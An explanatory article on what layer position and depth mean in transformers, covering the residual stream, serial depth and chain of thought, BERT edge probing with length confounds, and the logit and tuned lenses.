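# What layer position means in a transformer, and how depth is measured

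## Layers, the residual stream and four meanings of depth

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for instance, has 96. The layers share one design but have different learned weights, and each works on what the layers before it produced. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, often describe their findings by position in the stack. They might say that a model handles grammar in its early layers, recalls a fact in the middle ones, settles on an answer in the late ones, or processes a hard question "more deeply" than an easy one.

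These statements are about more than one quantity. Depth can mean a layer's number, the length of a chain of steps that depend on one another, the first layer where a piece of information can be decoded, or the layer where tampering changes the output. All four can differ for the same model on the same prompt.

### One pass through the model

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. After that it keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and can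 have tens of thousands in large models.

Current models mostly use pre-normalisation: before a part of a layer works on the stream, it takes a copy of the vector and rescales it to a standard size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations of such a layer. With $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, they come to

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

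$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_l$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, multiplies the streams at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the current position's stream. The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Researchers say that a sublayer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and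 "writes to" it when it adds its output.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, though it uses only the last position's prediction to choose the next token.

Since every write is an addition, the stream that enters a layer is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers wrote. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) presents this sum as exact, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats it as an approximation that leaves out normalisation. The two are compatible because the stream itself is an exact sum, but normalisation divides that sum by its overall size before a later sublayer receives it. The size depends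 on everything in the sum, so each write slightly changes the scale at which the sublayer receives all the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that normalisation can be treated as a fixed matrix plus a constant only while its scale is held constant.

This procedure is the same however hard the input is. In an ordinary model with 80 layers, a nursery rhyme and an olympiad problem both pass through all 80. (Not all models work this way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which layers run more than once.) So when researchers find that an ordinary model "uses more layers" on harder questions, they must be describing what the layers wrote or how much it mattered, not how many layers ran. How to interpret the finding then depends on which meaning of depth they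 have in mind.

### Four meanings

The simplest meaning of depth is the layer number, counted from the input. Papers differ on whether the first layer is layer 0 or layer 1; the equations above start from 0. To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually divide the layer number by the total number of layers to get the relative depth, so layer 20 of 40 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. "Layer" is an informal term, however, and with new architectures it can be hard to decide what counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as its own layer, and whether an attention layer isn't "deeper" than a single linear map.

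Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that can do many additions at once needs only three rounds, adding four pairs, then two pairs, then one. The serial depth is three, and extra hardware doesn't lower it as long as each addition takes two numbers.

Readout depth is the earliest layer at which a given decoding method can extract a given piece of information. The term has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies both, because a more powerful decoder may extract the same information several layers earlier.

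Causal depth is the layer or layers at which changing the internal state changes the output in question. It often spans a range of layers, and it too depends on how the state is changed.

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of tool. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of one layer, and its accuracy measures how well that method can recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from those states. A lens applies the model's final step to the stream at an earlier layer to show which next token already scores highest there. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures how much the output changes. Direct logit attribution splits a token's final logit into the amounts that each layer or component added to it directly.

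Probes and lenses give readout depths, and patching gives causal ones. Lincroft and colleagues show that the two can differ even at a single layer and token position in one prompt. They applied the lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20, on the word "Tower", it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. By a rule that counts an answer as present once it ranks first, "Paris" had not yet appeared. When they copied that state into a run about the Colosseum, which had produced "Rome" on its own, the model answered "Paris". One prompt pair proves little about language models in general, but it shows that a state can push the model towards an answer that the lens does not rank first. Conversely, a token that the lens ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end because later layers overwrote it.

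### Why the layer number is only an upper bound

The input to an attention head in layer 20 is the sum of the embedding and the forty outputs that the twenty earlier layers wrote, two per layer. The head need not depend on all of these. Its matrices may pick out a part of the stream that only the embedding wrote to, in which case its result depends on no earlier layer, leaving aside the scale factor from normalisation. The same head could have done the same work in layer 0, and the chain of computation behind its output is only one layer long. The layer number limits serial depth from above, because the chain can't be longer than the stack up to that point, but it sets no useful limit from below.

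Ferrando and colleagues make this concrete with a stripped-down model of two attention layers, in which each layer is just a matrix, $W^1$ or $W^2$. For an input $x$ and an unembedding $W_U$, multiplying out the layers gives

$$f(x) = xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

Each term is one path through the network. The first goes straight from embedding to output, two terms pass through a single layer, and only the last applies the second layer to the output of the first. A model of this simple kind with 32 layers would have $2^{32}$ paths, about 4.3 billion. About 600 million would pass through exactly 16 layers, and only one through all 32. The number of paths does not determine how much each contributes, and real models have MLPs, whose nonlinearity prevents such a clean expansion. But the same pattern of dependence holds in real models. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes,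 additive writes mean that any component's output can influence any component downstream, so the natural diagram of a transformer has connections that skip layers.

Wang looked for evidence of such long jumps in the weights of a trained model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 heads. For every pair of components, he computed how well the directions that one writes to line up with the directions that the other reads from, and compared the result with chance. Heads and neurons in every layer read the embedding more strongly than chance would predict. For neurons, the share of pairs aligned above chance minus the share below it rose from 8% in the first layer to 88% in the last. Heads in layer 0 were poorly aligned with the heads of layers 1 to 7 but strongly aligned with those of layers 10 and 11. Among the head pairs that stood out from others of their kind, the median distance between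 writer and reader was five layers, compared with four for all the pairs that the architecture allows.

A model's weights show which channels it could use, but a channel may carry nothing on a particular prompt. Csordás and colleagues took measurements while Llama 3.1 70B ran on school mathematics problems. They removed one layer's contribution from another layer's input to see which layers build directly on which, and found that the interacting layers were not necessarily near each other.

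Some computations need steps that run in sequence. The standard example is the induction head, which lets a model continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. In the usual mechanism, a first head marks each position with the identity of the token before it, and a second head searches for the mark that matches the current token. The second head needs the first head's result, so it must be in a later layer. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that a head in layer 4 writes most strongly into the part of every induction head that does the matching. The induction heads are therefore in layer 5 or later, although the mechanism requires only two dependent attention steps.

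The maximum length of the chain can also be counted in arithmetic steps instead of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each, allow any amount of parallel work, and find the longest path from input to output. A sum of $n$ terms then takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, as with the eight numbers above. For a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the layers take 2, 4 and 3 steps, or 9 in total. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion one. These are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The team's automatic calculator, which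 misses some shortcuts, gives 5,728 for the smaller model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a somewhat different set of elementary operations and arrive at a convenient formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the stream and $S$ the length of the input in tokens. With a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer takes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, so 32 layers take 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total, while doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. This explains why the paper finds a strong, though imperfect, correlation between the number of layers and its measure across open models. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have far more steps per layer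 than the others. For DeepSeek, the paper attributes this to a flaw in its own definition, which gives full weight to long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

So the layer count is a decent stand-in for the serial depth that a conventional architecture makes available. None of these formulas measures how much of that depth a model uses on a given question, since they give the same value for the nursery rhyme and the olympiad problem if the two are equally long.

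### Further tokens add further steps

All of this concerns a single pass. To produce a second token, the model appends the first one to its input and runs again. Attention in layer 5 can read the streams of earlier positions only as they stood on entering layer 5, so it has no access to what layer 30 computed there. A result from layer 30 can reach layer 5 only in a later pass, through an emitted token that reflects it. That token enters at the bottom of the stack as an embedding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, as the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers to earlier ones.

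Each new token can therefore lengthen the longest chain by another full stack of layers. An 80-layer model that runs 100 times in a row can chain up to 8,000 layers, but each run can pass only one token from the top of the stack back to the bottom, which carries at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 130,000.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without chain of thought, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input. With $T$ steps of chain of thought, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of $T$ gates can. In experiments on tasks that are hard to parallelise, such as repeated squaring, chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially for models with few layers. According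 to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the model's abilities expand only slightly if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. A number of steps proportional to the input length adds a clear new ability, and with polynomially many steps the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These results establish what a transformer could do on ever longer inputs with suitable weights, but not whether training would find those weights.

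The boundary between passes also affects quoted figures for serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues both study reasoning that humans can't read, so they count only the longest stretch between readable tokens, restarting the count at each one. This choice matters a good deal for a model like DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound at 23,571 steps, close to the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth is roughly 48 times greater in the worst case, and perhaps a third of that in practice because the model usually stops early. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also referring to serial depth when he wrote that the computation graph of Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4"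 in depth.

A comparison of two answers must therefore distinguish the depth of each pass from the number of passes. A model that writes a page of working before it answers a hard question performs a longer serial computation than one that answers at once, even if every token goes through the layers in the same way.

### A four-layer example

A four-layer model, with layers numbered from 1, is enough to show the remaining ambiguities. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and consider the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". A positive difference means the correct answer, Canberra, has the higher logit. The numbers in this example are invented.

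| Stage | Adds to the difference | Difference afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | | −1.0 |
| Layer 1 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Layer 2 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Layer 4 | +1.3 | 1.0 |

Three reasonable rules give different layers for when the model arrives at "Canberra". The right answer first leads after layer 2, falls behind in layer 3, and leads for good only after layer 4. Averaging the layers, with each weighted by its positive contribution, gives (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.3) / 2.9, or about 2.8. In a model with 80 layers instead of four, the same relative positions would be layers 40, 80 and 56.

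None of these numbers measures serial depth. The table would look the same whether all four layers read only the embedding, so the longest chain of dependent layers has length one, or each layer depended on the output of the one before, so the chain has length four.

Causal depth is harder to measure because removing one layer can change what later layers write. Subtracting layer 2's contribution of 1.2 from the final difference leaves −0.2, so "Sydney" wins and the model appears to need layer 2 to get the answer right. This calculation assumes that layers 3 and 4 would still write exactly what they wrote before. But Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear away what other components have written, by reading it in and writing out its negative. Suppose layer 3 was doing this to part of layer 2's output. Without layer 2, layer 3 would have nothing to clear away and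 would add nothing, so the final difference would be −1.0 + 0.4 + 1.3 = 0.7. "Canberra" would still win, by a slightly smaller margin, and layer 2 would look almost dispensable.

Direct logit attribution corresponds to the first calculation: it attributes 1.2 to layer 2, the amount that layer added in the original run. An ablation in a running model, where later layers respond to the change, corresponds to the second and finds an effect of 0.3. There are also intermediate versions. Csordás and colleagues ran one experiment in which they skipped a layer and let the change affect all later layers, and another in which they removed a layer's contribution from each later layer's input, recorded the later layer's immediate response, and did not pass the change on. A statement such as "layer 2 matters" therefore has a definite meaning only if it is clear how the later layers are allowed to respond.

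The example also ignores the final normalisation, which in a real model divides the stream by its overall size before the unembedding. In RMSNorm, a common variant, the learned gains can be folded into the unembedding matrix, leaving only division by a positive number. This division can change the size of a lead at any stage, but not which of the two answers is ahead. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it. If its size were 1 after layer 2 and 2 after layer 4, normalisation would turn the leads of 0.6 and 1.0 into 0.6 and 0.5, and a lens would show "Canberra" further ahead after layer 2 than at the end.

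## BERT and the order of linguistic tasks

The four-layer example included a weighted average of layer numbers. The best-known measure of this kind comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied BERT, a transformer with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. BERT takes in a whole passage at once instead of writing text one token at a time. Each position can attend to words on both sides, and the model learns by filling in words missing from the passage.

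Older language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One tagged each word with its part of speech, and the next parsed the sentence into phrases and grammatical links. Later programs identified named entities (the names of people, places and organisations), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues reported that the information for these tasks becomes available in BERT in the same order, with parts of speech in the lowest layers and coreference in the highest.

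### How probe scores become a layer number

Their method, edge probing, turns every task into labeling one or two stretches of text, called spans. In the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", one probe should label "Pierre Vinken" as a person, based on the vectors for that span. Another should use those vectors and the one for "join" to label Pierre Vinken as the one who does the joining. BERT's weights stay fixed while the probes train. As *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) notes, the probe has access only to the vectors inside the spans. Anything it extracts about the rest of the sentence must therefore have reached those vectors through BERT's attention.

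The probe doesn't receive one layer's vectors but a weighted mix of several layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which uses the same measure to study how syntactic structure builds up over the layers, writes the mix for token $i$ as

$$m_i^{\ell} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} w_k h_i^k$$

Here $h_i^k$ is the token's vector after layer $k$, where layer 0 is the embedding. The weights $w_k$ are positive and sum to 1. They and the scale $\gamma$ are trained jointly with the probe.

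This gives two ways to assign a layer to a task. For the centre of gravity, Tenney and colleagues let the probe mix all the layers and took the average layer number under the learned weights, $\sum_k k\,w_k$. For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes. The first had only the embedding, the next had layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack of $L$ layers. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, then layer $\ell$ gets credit for the improvement it brings:

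$$\Delta(\ell) = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1), \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta(\ell)}$$

Suppose a four-layer model gives scores of 88, 92, 95, 96 and 96 for layers 0 to 4. The improvements are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 8, or about 1.6.

The calculation leaves out the 88 points scored with the embedding alone, because the denominator is the final score minus the score at layer 0. For parts of speech, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that 89% of the tags are already correct at layer 0, before any attention. The expected layer therefore mostly describes the minority of words whose tag depends on context.

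The average can also fall on a layer that brings no improvement. If half of the improvement comes in layer 1 and half in layer 11, the expected layer is 6. The two measures also differ a good deal. In BERT-large, the paper found the improvements mostly in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights mostly in layers 9 to 20. A plausible explanation is that a probe can get many easy examples right from the early layers, but a probe with access to all the layers does better by drawing on later ones, where the hard examples are also resolved. Whatever the explanation, the same model and kind of probe give an early or a late position depending on which measure the researcher picks.

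Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions through the layers for single sentences and found that the order can differ from the average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" is a team. The probes identified its semantic role, the thing being smoked, by layers 2 to 3, but its entity label changed from a place to an organisation only in layers 3 to 7. The role therefore came before the entity type, against the usual order. A sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview" followed the usual order. The part of speech for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity label changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the role of agent became a candidate in layers 6 to 9.

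A traditional pipeline implies serial depth, since the parser depends on the tagger's output. The expected layer is the average depth at which probes can read out the information, so the probes could give the same order even if BERT computed entity types and semantic roles independently.

### Longer spans, later layers

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, accept the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but dispute the interpretation. They suspect that the tasks differ in more than linguistic level. An entity name is usually a few words long, while two mentions of the same person can be far apart. If long-distance examples need more layers whatever the task, a task with many of them will have a high expected layer for that reason alone.

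They called the distance in question context length. For a task with one span it is the length of the span, and for a task with two it is the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one. They then probed BERT-base on seven tasks:

- named entities;
- constituents, meaning the type of a phrase;
- grammatical dependencies;
- semantic roles;
- semantic proto-roles, which are finer properties such as whether a participant was aware of the event;
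- relation classification, the relation between two marked expressions;
- coreference.

Part-of-speech tagging, the bottom stage of the pipeline, was not among them. Each tag belongs to one word, so there would have been no length to vary.

In the first experiment, they computed the expected layer only from examples up to a maximum length, which they raised step by step. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. Next, they sorted the test examples into ranges three tokens wide (0 to 2, 3 to 5 and so on, with an open range at the top) and computed a separate expected layer for each range. They used the same probes throughout, trained on examples of all lengths, and sorted examples by length only at test time.

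Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range, but a higher one when all the dependencies had length 9 or more and all the entities had length 3 to 5. The order of semantic roles and constituents also reversed. Roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every length range, but a lower one when all the roles had length 0 to 2 and all the constituents had length 9 or more.

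A small example with invented values shows how this can happen.

| | Layer on short examples | Layer on long examples | Share of short examples | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task A | 3 | 8 | 90% | 3.5 |
| Task B | 2 | 7 | 20% | 6.0 |

Task B is one layer earlier than task A at either length, but 2.5 layers later on average, because most of its examples are long. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If task A had B's mix of lengths, its average would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.0, one layer later than B's.

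Slobodkin and colleagues made this correction for every pair of tasks. For each length range $c$ they took the difference between the two expected layers, and then averaged the differences using the length distribution of one of the tasks:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{1 \to 2} = \sum_c \left(E_2(c) - E_1(c)\right) P_1(c)$$

The abbreviation stands for natural direct effect, which in causal analysis is the part of an effect that does not pass through an intermediate variable, here length. In one case, the gap between two tasks was close to zero before the correction, which changed it by 1.24 layers and made it more than 50 times as large. In another, the gap shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%, to about 0.12. These changes are substantial in a 12-layer model. For some pairs of tasks, the order depended on which task supplied the length distribution.

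Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing a length distribution for each task. This is weaker evidence against a fixed order than it sounds, because 196 is fewer than 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings. Reaching them also meant choosing each task's lengths separately, including mixes that would not occur in ordinary text. Some gaps, such as the one between semantic roles and coreference, could shrink to almost nothing but did not reverse.

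When the lengths are equal, dependencies come before entities, and constituents before semantic roles, in every length range. Both orders agree with the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues described. The uneven mix of lengths produced the "wrong" order in these two pairs. The paper therefore establishes that an uncorrected ranking is weak evidence for any sequence of processing, because the ranking partly reflects the datasets, but it does not establish a different sequence in BERT.

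### What controlling for length can repair

Comparing two tasks within each length range removes the kind of reversal in the table. Matching the mix of lengths in their test sets may not remove it, because the pooled expected layer doesn't necessarily weight each range by its share of the examples. If the score is plain accuracy, the weight is the range's share of the total improvement between layer 0 and the last layer.

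Suppose half of the examples in each task are short, and the expected layers are the same as in the table. If the probes for task A improve by 40 points on short examples and 5 on long ones, A's pooled expected layer is (40 × 3 + 5 × 8) / 45, or about 3.6. If the probes for task B improve by 5 points on short examples and 40 on long ones, its pooled expected layer is (5 × 2 + 40 × 7) / 45, or about 6.4. Task A again looks earlier although it is later at each length, even though both tasks now have the same mix of lengths. The formula of Slobodkin and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes the difference within each range before averaging. For comparing several tasks, they recommend a table of expected layers by range, which is better still because it doesn't depend on any particular mix.

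Other differences between the tasks remain. Slobodkin and colleagues took their proto-roles, dependencies and relations from three separate datasets and the other four tasks from a fourth, so a comparison at equal length may still compare different kinds of text. The tasks may also differ in word frequency, the number of possible labels, and the share of examples that can be solved from the embedding alone. Researchers can control for each difference they think of, but each control makes the groups of examples smaller. Slobodkin and colleagues already had to use ranges three tokens wide to keep at least 1% of the examples in each range.

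Their context length is also only a proxy for how much text the model needs, because an example can be short by this definition and still depend on words at the other end of the sentence. "Toronto" is a single word, so it counts as a very short entity example, but BERT has to use "smoked" and "playoffs" to label it as a team. The probes got the label right only after several layers.

Whether to remove the effect of length depends on the question being asked. Coreference often links distant words, and that distance is part of the phenomenon, so a study of where to find coreference information in BERT for ordinary newspaper text should include long examples. But a study claiming that BERT handles coreference late *because it is a matter of meaning* needs to compare examples of equal length. Tenney and colleagues' conclusion is about linguistic levels, so it needs the equal-length comparison.

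The measured order also depends on the probe, whatever examples are chosen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt that makes the language model produce the label, and computed centres of gravity for five of the tasks. Semantic roles, constituents and coreference all had lower centres of gravity than parts of speech, which Tenney and colleagues placed lowest. Parts of speech and constituents also appeared in higher layers, on average, than with a conventional probe. The paper concludes that different probing methods can give drastically different results and recommends using several.

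### Input effects in decoder models

BERT is an old model, and current language models are nearly all decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens. Length and wording affect layer measurements in these models too. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed several such measurements, among them prompt entropy, which describes how widely a prompt's token vectors spread out at a given layer. To calculate it, one stacks the vectors into a matrix $Z$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and divides them by their sum to get fractions $p_i$. The entropy is then

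$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when all the token vectors point in the same direction, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the $n$ vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another.

On Wikipedia text, the entropy in Pythia 410M, a small decoder, falls sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learn, and they found the same dip in a model that predicts images patch by patch. The middle layers of BERT and Pythia thus have quite different contents despite being at the same relative depth, so we can't assume that a finding about BERT's middle layers also holds for Pythia's.

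They then changed the text they fed to Pythia. In one test they replaced random tokens with others from the same prompt, so that half the tokens in a sentence about gold coins might become "Mint". As the share of replacements rose, entropy dropped steeply in the middle layers. In another test they drew the replacements from the whole vocabulary, which turned the prompt into gibberish and raised entropy mostly in the first few layers. Longer prompts had higher entropy, as expected from the formula, since the maximum grows with the number of tokens. After normalisation, entropy still grew with length, but more slowly.

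Prompt entropy measures the spread of the vectors rather than what can be decoded from them, so it is not a readout depth. These tests also cover only one small model, but they show that a layer-by-layer profile can change shape for reasons unrelated to reasoning or difficulty. A worked algebra solution repeats the same few symbols far more than a news article does. If the two have different profiles, repetition is an explanation to rule out before attributing the difference to the difficulty of the mathematics. The same applies to prompt length, because questions that combine more facts tend to be longer.

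Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a response that a model is writing. They trained a separate probe for each layer of Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The error was large in the early layers, fell mainly through the middle third of the network, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. Shahout and colleagues had earlier found layers 8 to 15 most informative for a similar purpose, using a nonlinear classifier that sorted the remaining length into bins. Merzouk and colleagues swept only one model with one kind of probe, so they describe the location as "dependent on the setup" and do not try to settle which layers are right.

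### Finding information and using it

A high probe score may reflect the probe and the test set as much as the model. Edge probes often score about as well on an encoder with random weights as on a trained one, partly because they can memorise which words go with which labels. Once researchers remove such biases from the datasets, the trained encoders score clearly higher. Merzouk and colleagues guarded against a related problem by training identical probes on shuffled targets. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics problems, the shuffled probes' estimates of the remaining length were off by about 67 tokens on average, hardly better than the 70 from always guessing the median. The probe trained on the real targets was off by 34.5, so the hidden states do contain information about the remaining length.

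Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the model uses that information. They added multiples of the direction the probe had learned to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B while the model was writing. At layer 24, the average response length rose smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens over a moderate range of strengths, compared with 227 tokens without the intervention. At layer 16, a small push towards longer responses made 67% of them reach the cutoff of 1,024 tokens. At layer 8, the same push made responses shorter.

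The probe used all of these layers to make its predictions, so its ability to use a layer was a poor guide to the effect of intervening there. The clean result at layer 24 shows only that pushing the state in this direction can change the length of responses. Merzouk and colleagues did not compare this direction with random ones, and they chose the layer after seeing the results. They also point out that Llama may never use the direction when it generates text without intervention. Testing this would require removing or replacing the natural activity along the direction and checking whether the length of the responses changes.

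## Reading predictions from the middle layers

Unlike a probe, the logit lens requires no training and no choice of which property to look for. nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2 on the forum LessWrong. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, add a correction for each layer. The three methods can place the same information at quite different depths.

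### The logit lens on GPT-2

To apply the lens at layer $\ell$, one passes the residual stream there through the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation, the kind that GPT-2 uses. One can compare the result directly with the model's real output $p$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out the assumption behind this. If $F_k(h_k)$ is everything that layer $k$ writes, the real output of a model with $L$ layers is

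$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\right)\right)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It therefore shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

In the largest, 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist applied the lens to a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes gave tokens of the right part of speech or style. The guesses then improved gradually, often coming close to the final distribution long before the last layer. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" before the final prediction of a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

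GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to a token's own embedding mostly returns that token. After one layer, the lens output already resembled the final prediction more than the input. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, however. An addendum prompted by readers' comments cited this to soften the post's initial suggestion that the model discards its input immediately.

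In one test text, the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, but at the last position the lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers. Those layers may have copied the word from its earlier position, or the last position may already have held it in a form that the lens could not show.

### When the lens can't read what is there

GPT-2's middle layers mostly store information in the form that the final step uses, although they don't have to. nostalgebraist gives two reasons for this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so whatever the layer doesn't change keeps its old form. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. The penalty would be 16 for a single change of size 4, but only 4 in total for four changes of size 1. Belrose and colleagues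 found that in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, every layer's update pointed slightly towards a lower prediction error at least 95% of the time, as one would expect if the layers refine a shared guess.

The logit lens could fail on a network that performs the same computation as one it reads correctly. In nostalgebraist's example, each layer first rotates the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, but it changes the vector's coordinates, so the unembedding multiplies the wrong numbers.

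An invented stream with only two entries makes the problem concrete. Leaving normalisation aside, let the first entry be the logit for "Rome" and the second the logit for "Paris". At layer 20 the state is (0, 1), so the lens shows "Paris". A later layer adds (1, −1), which gives (1, 0), and the model answers "Rome". Two accounts fit these numbers:

- The model had already worked out "Rome" by layer 20, but its middle layers store the two cities in swapped entries. The later layer only swapped them back.
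- At layer 20, the second entry meant that the prompt mentions the Colosseum. The later layer then looked up the city.

On the first account, the model has computed the answer but the lens can't decode it, while on the second, the model hasn't computed it yet. In both cases, the lens shows "Paris" at layer 20, which is a wrong description of the state. So the layer where an answer first appears under the logit lens is the depth at which that lens can decode it, and not necessarily the layer where the model computed it.

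### The tuned lens

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. An extension by nostalgebraist, which keeps the model's last layer as part of the lens, only partly fixed the problem in GPT-Neo.

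The logit lens can also be biased, meaning that it favours certain tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$. If $p$ gives "Rome" and "Paris" a probability of 0.5 each and $q$ gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. Between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, the bias was only 0.0068 bits.

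The paper identifies two causes. First, the later layers may add something whose average is far from zero. The final step is trained on states that include this constant part, but the logit lens leaves it out. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the statistical pattern of the states differed more between layers that were further apart, and a few entries with extreme values appeared abruptly in an early layer.

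The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, a matrix $A_\ell$ followed by a constant vector $b_\ell$, for each layer:

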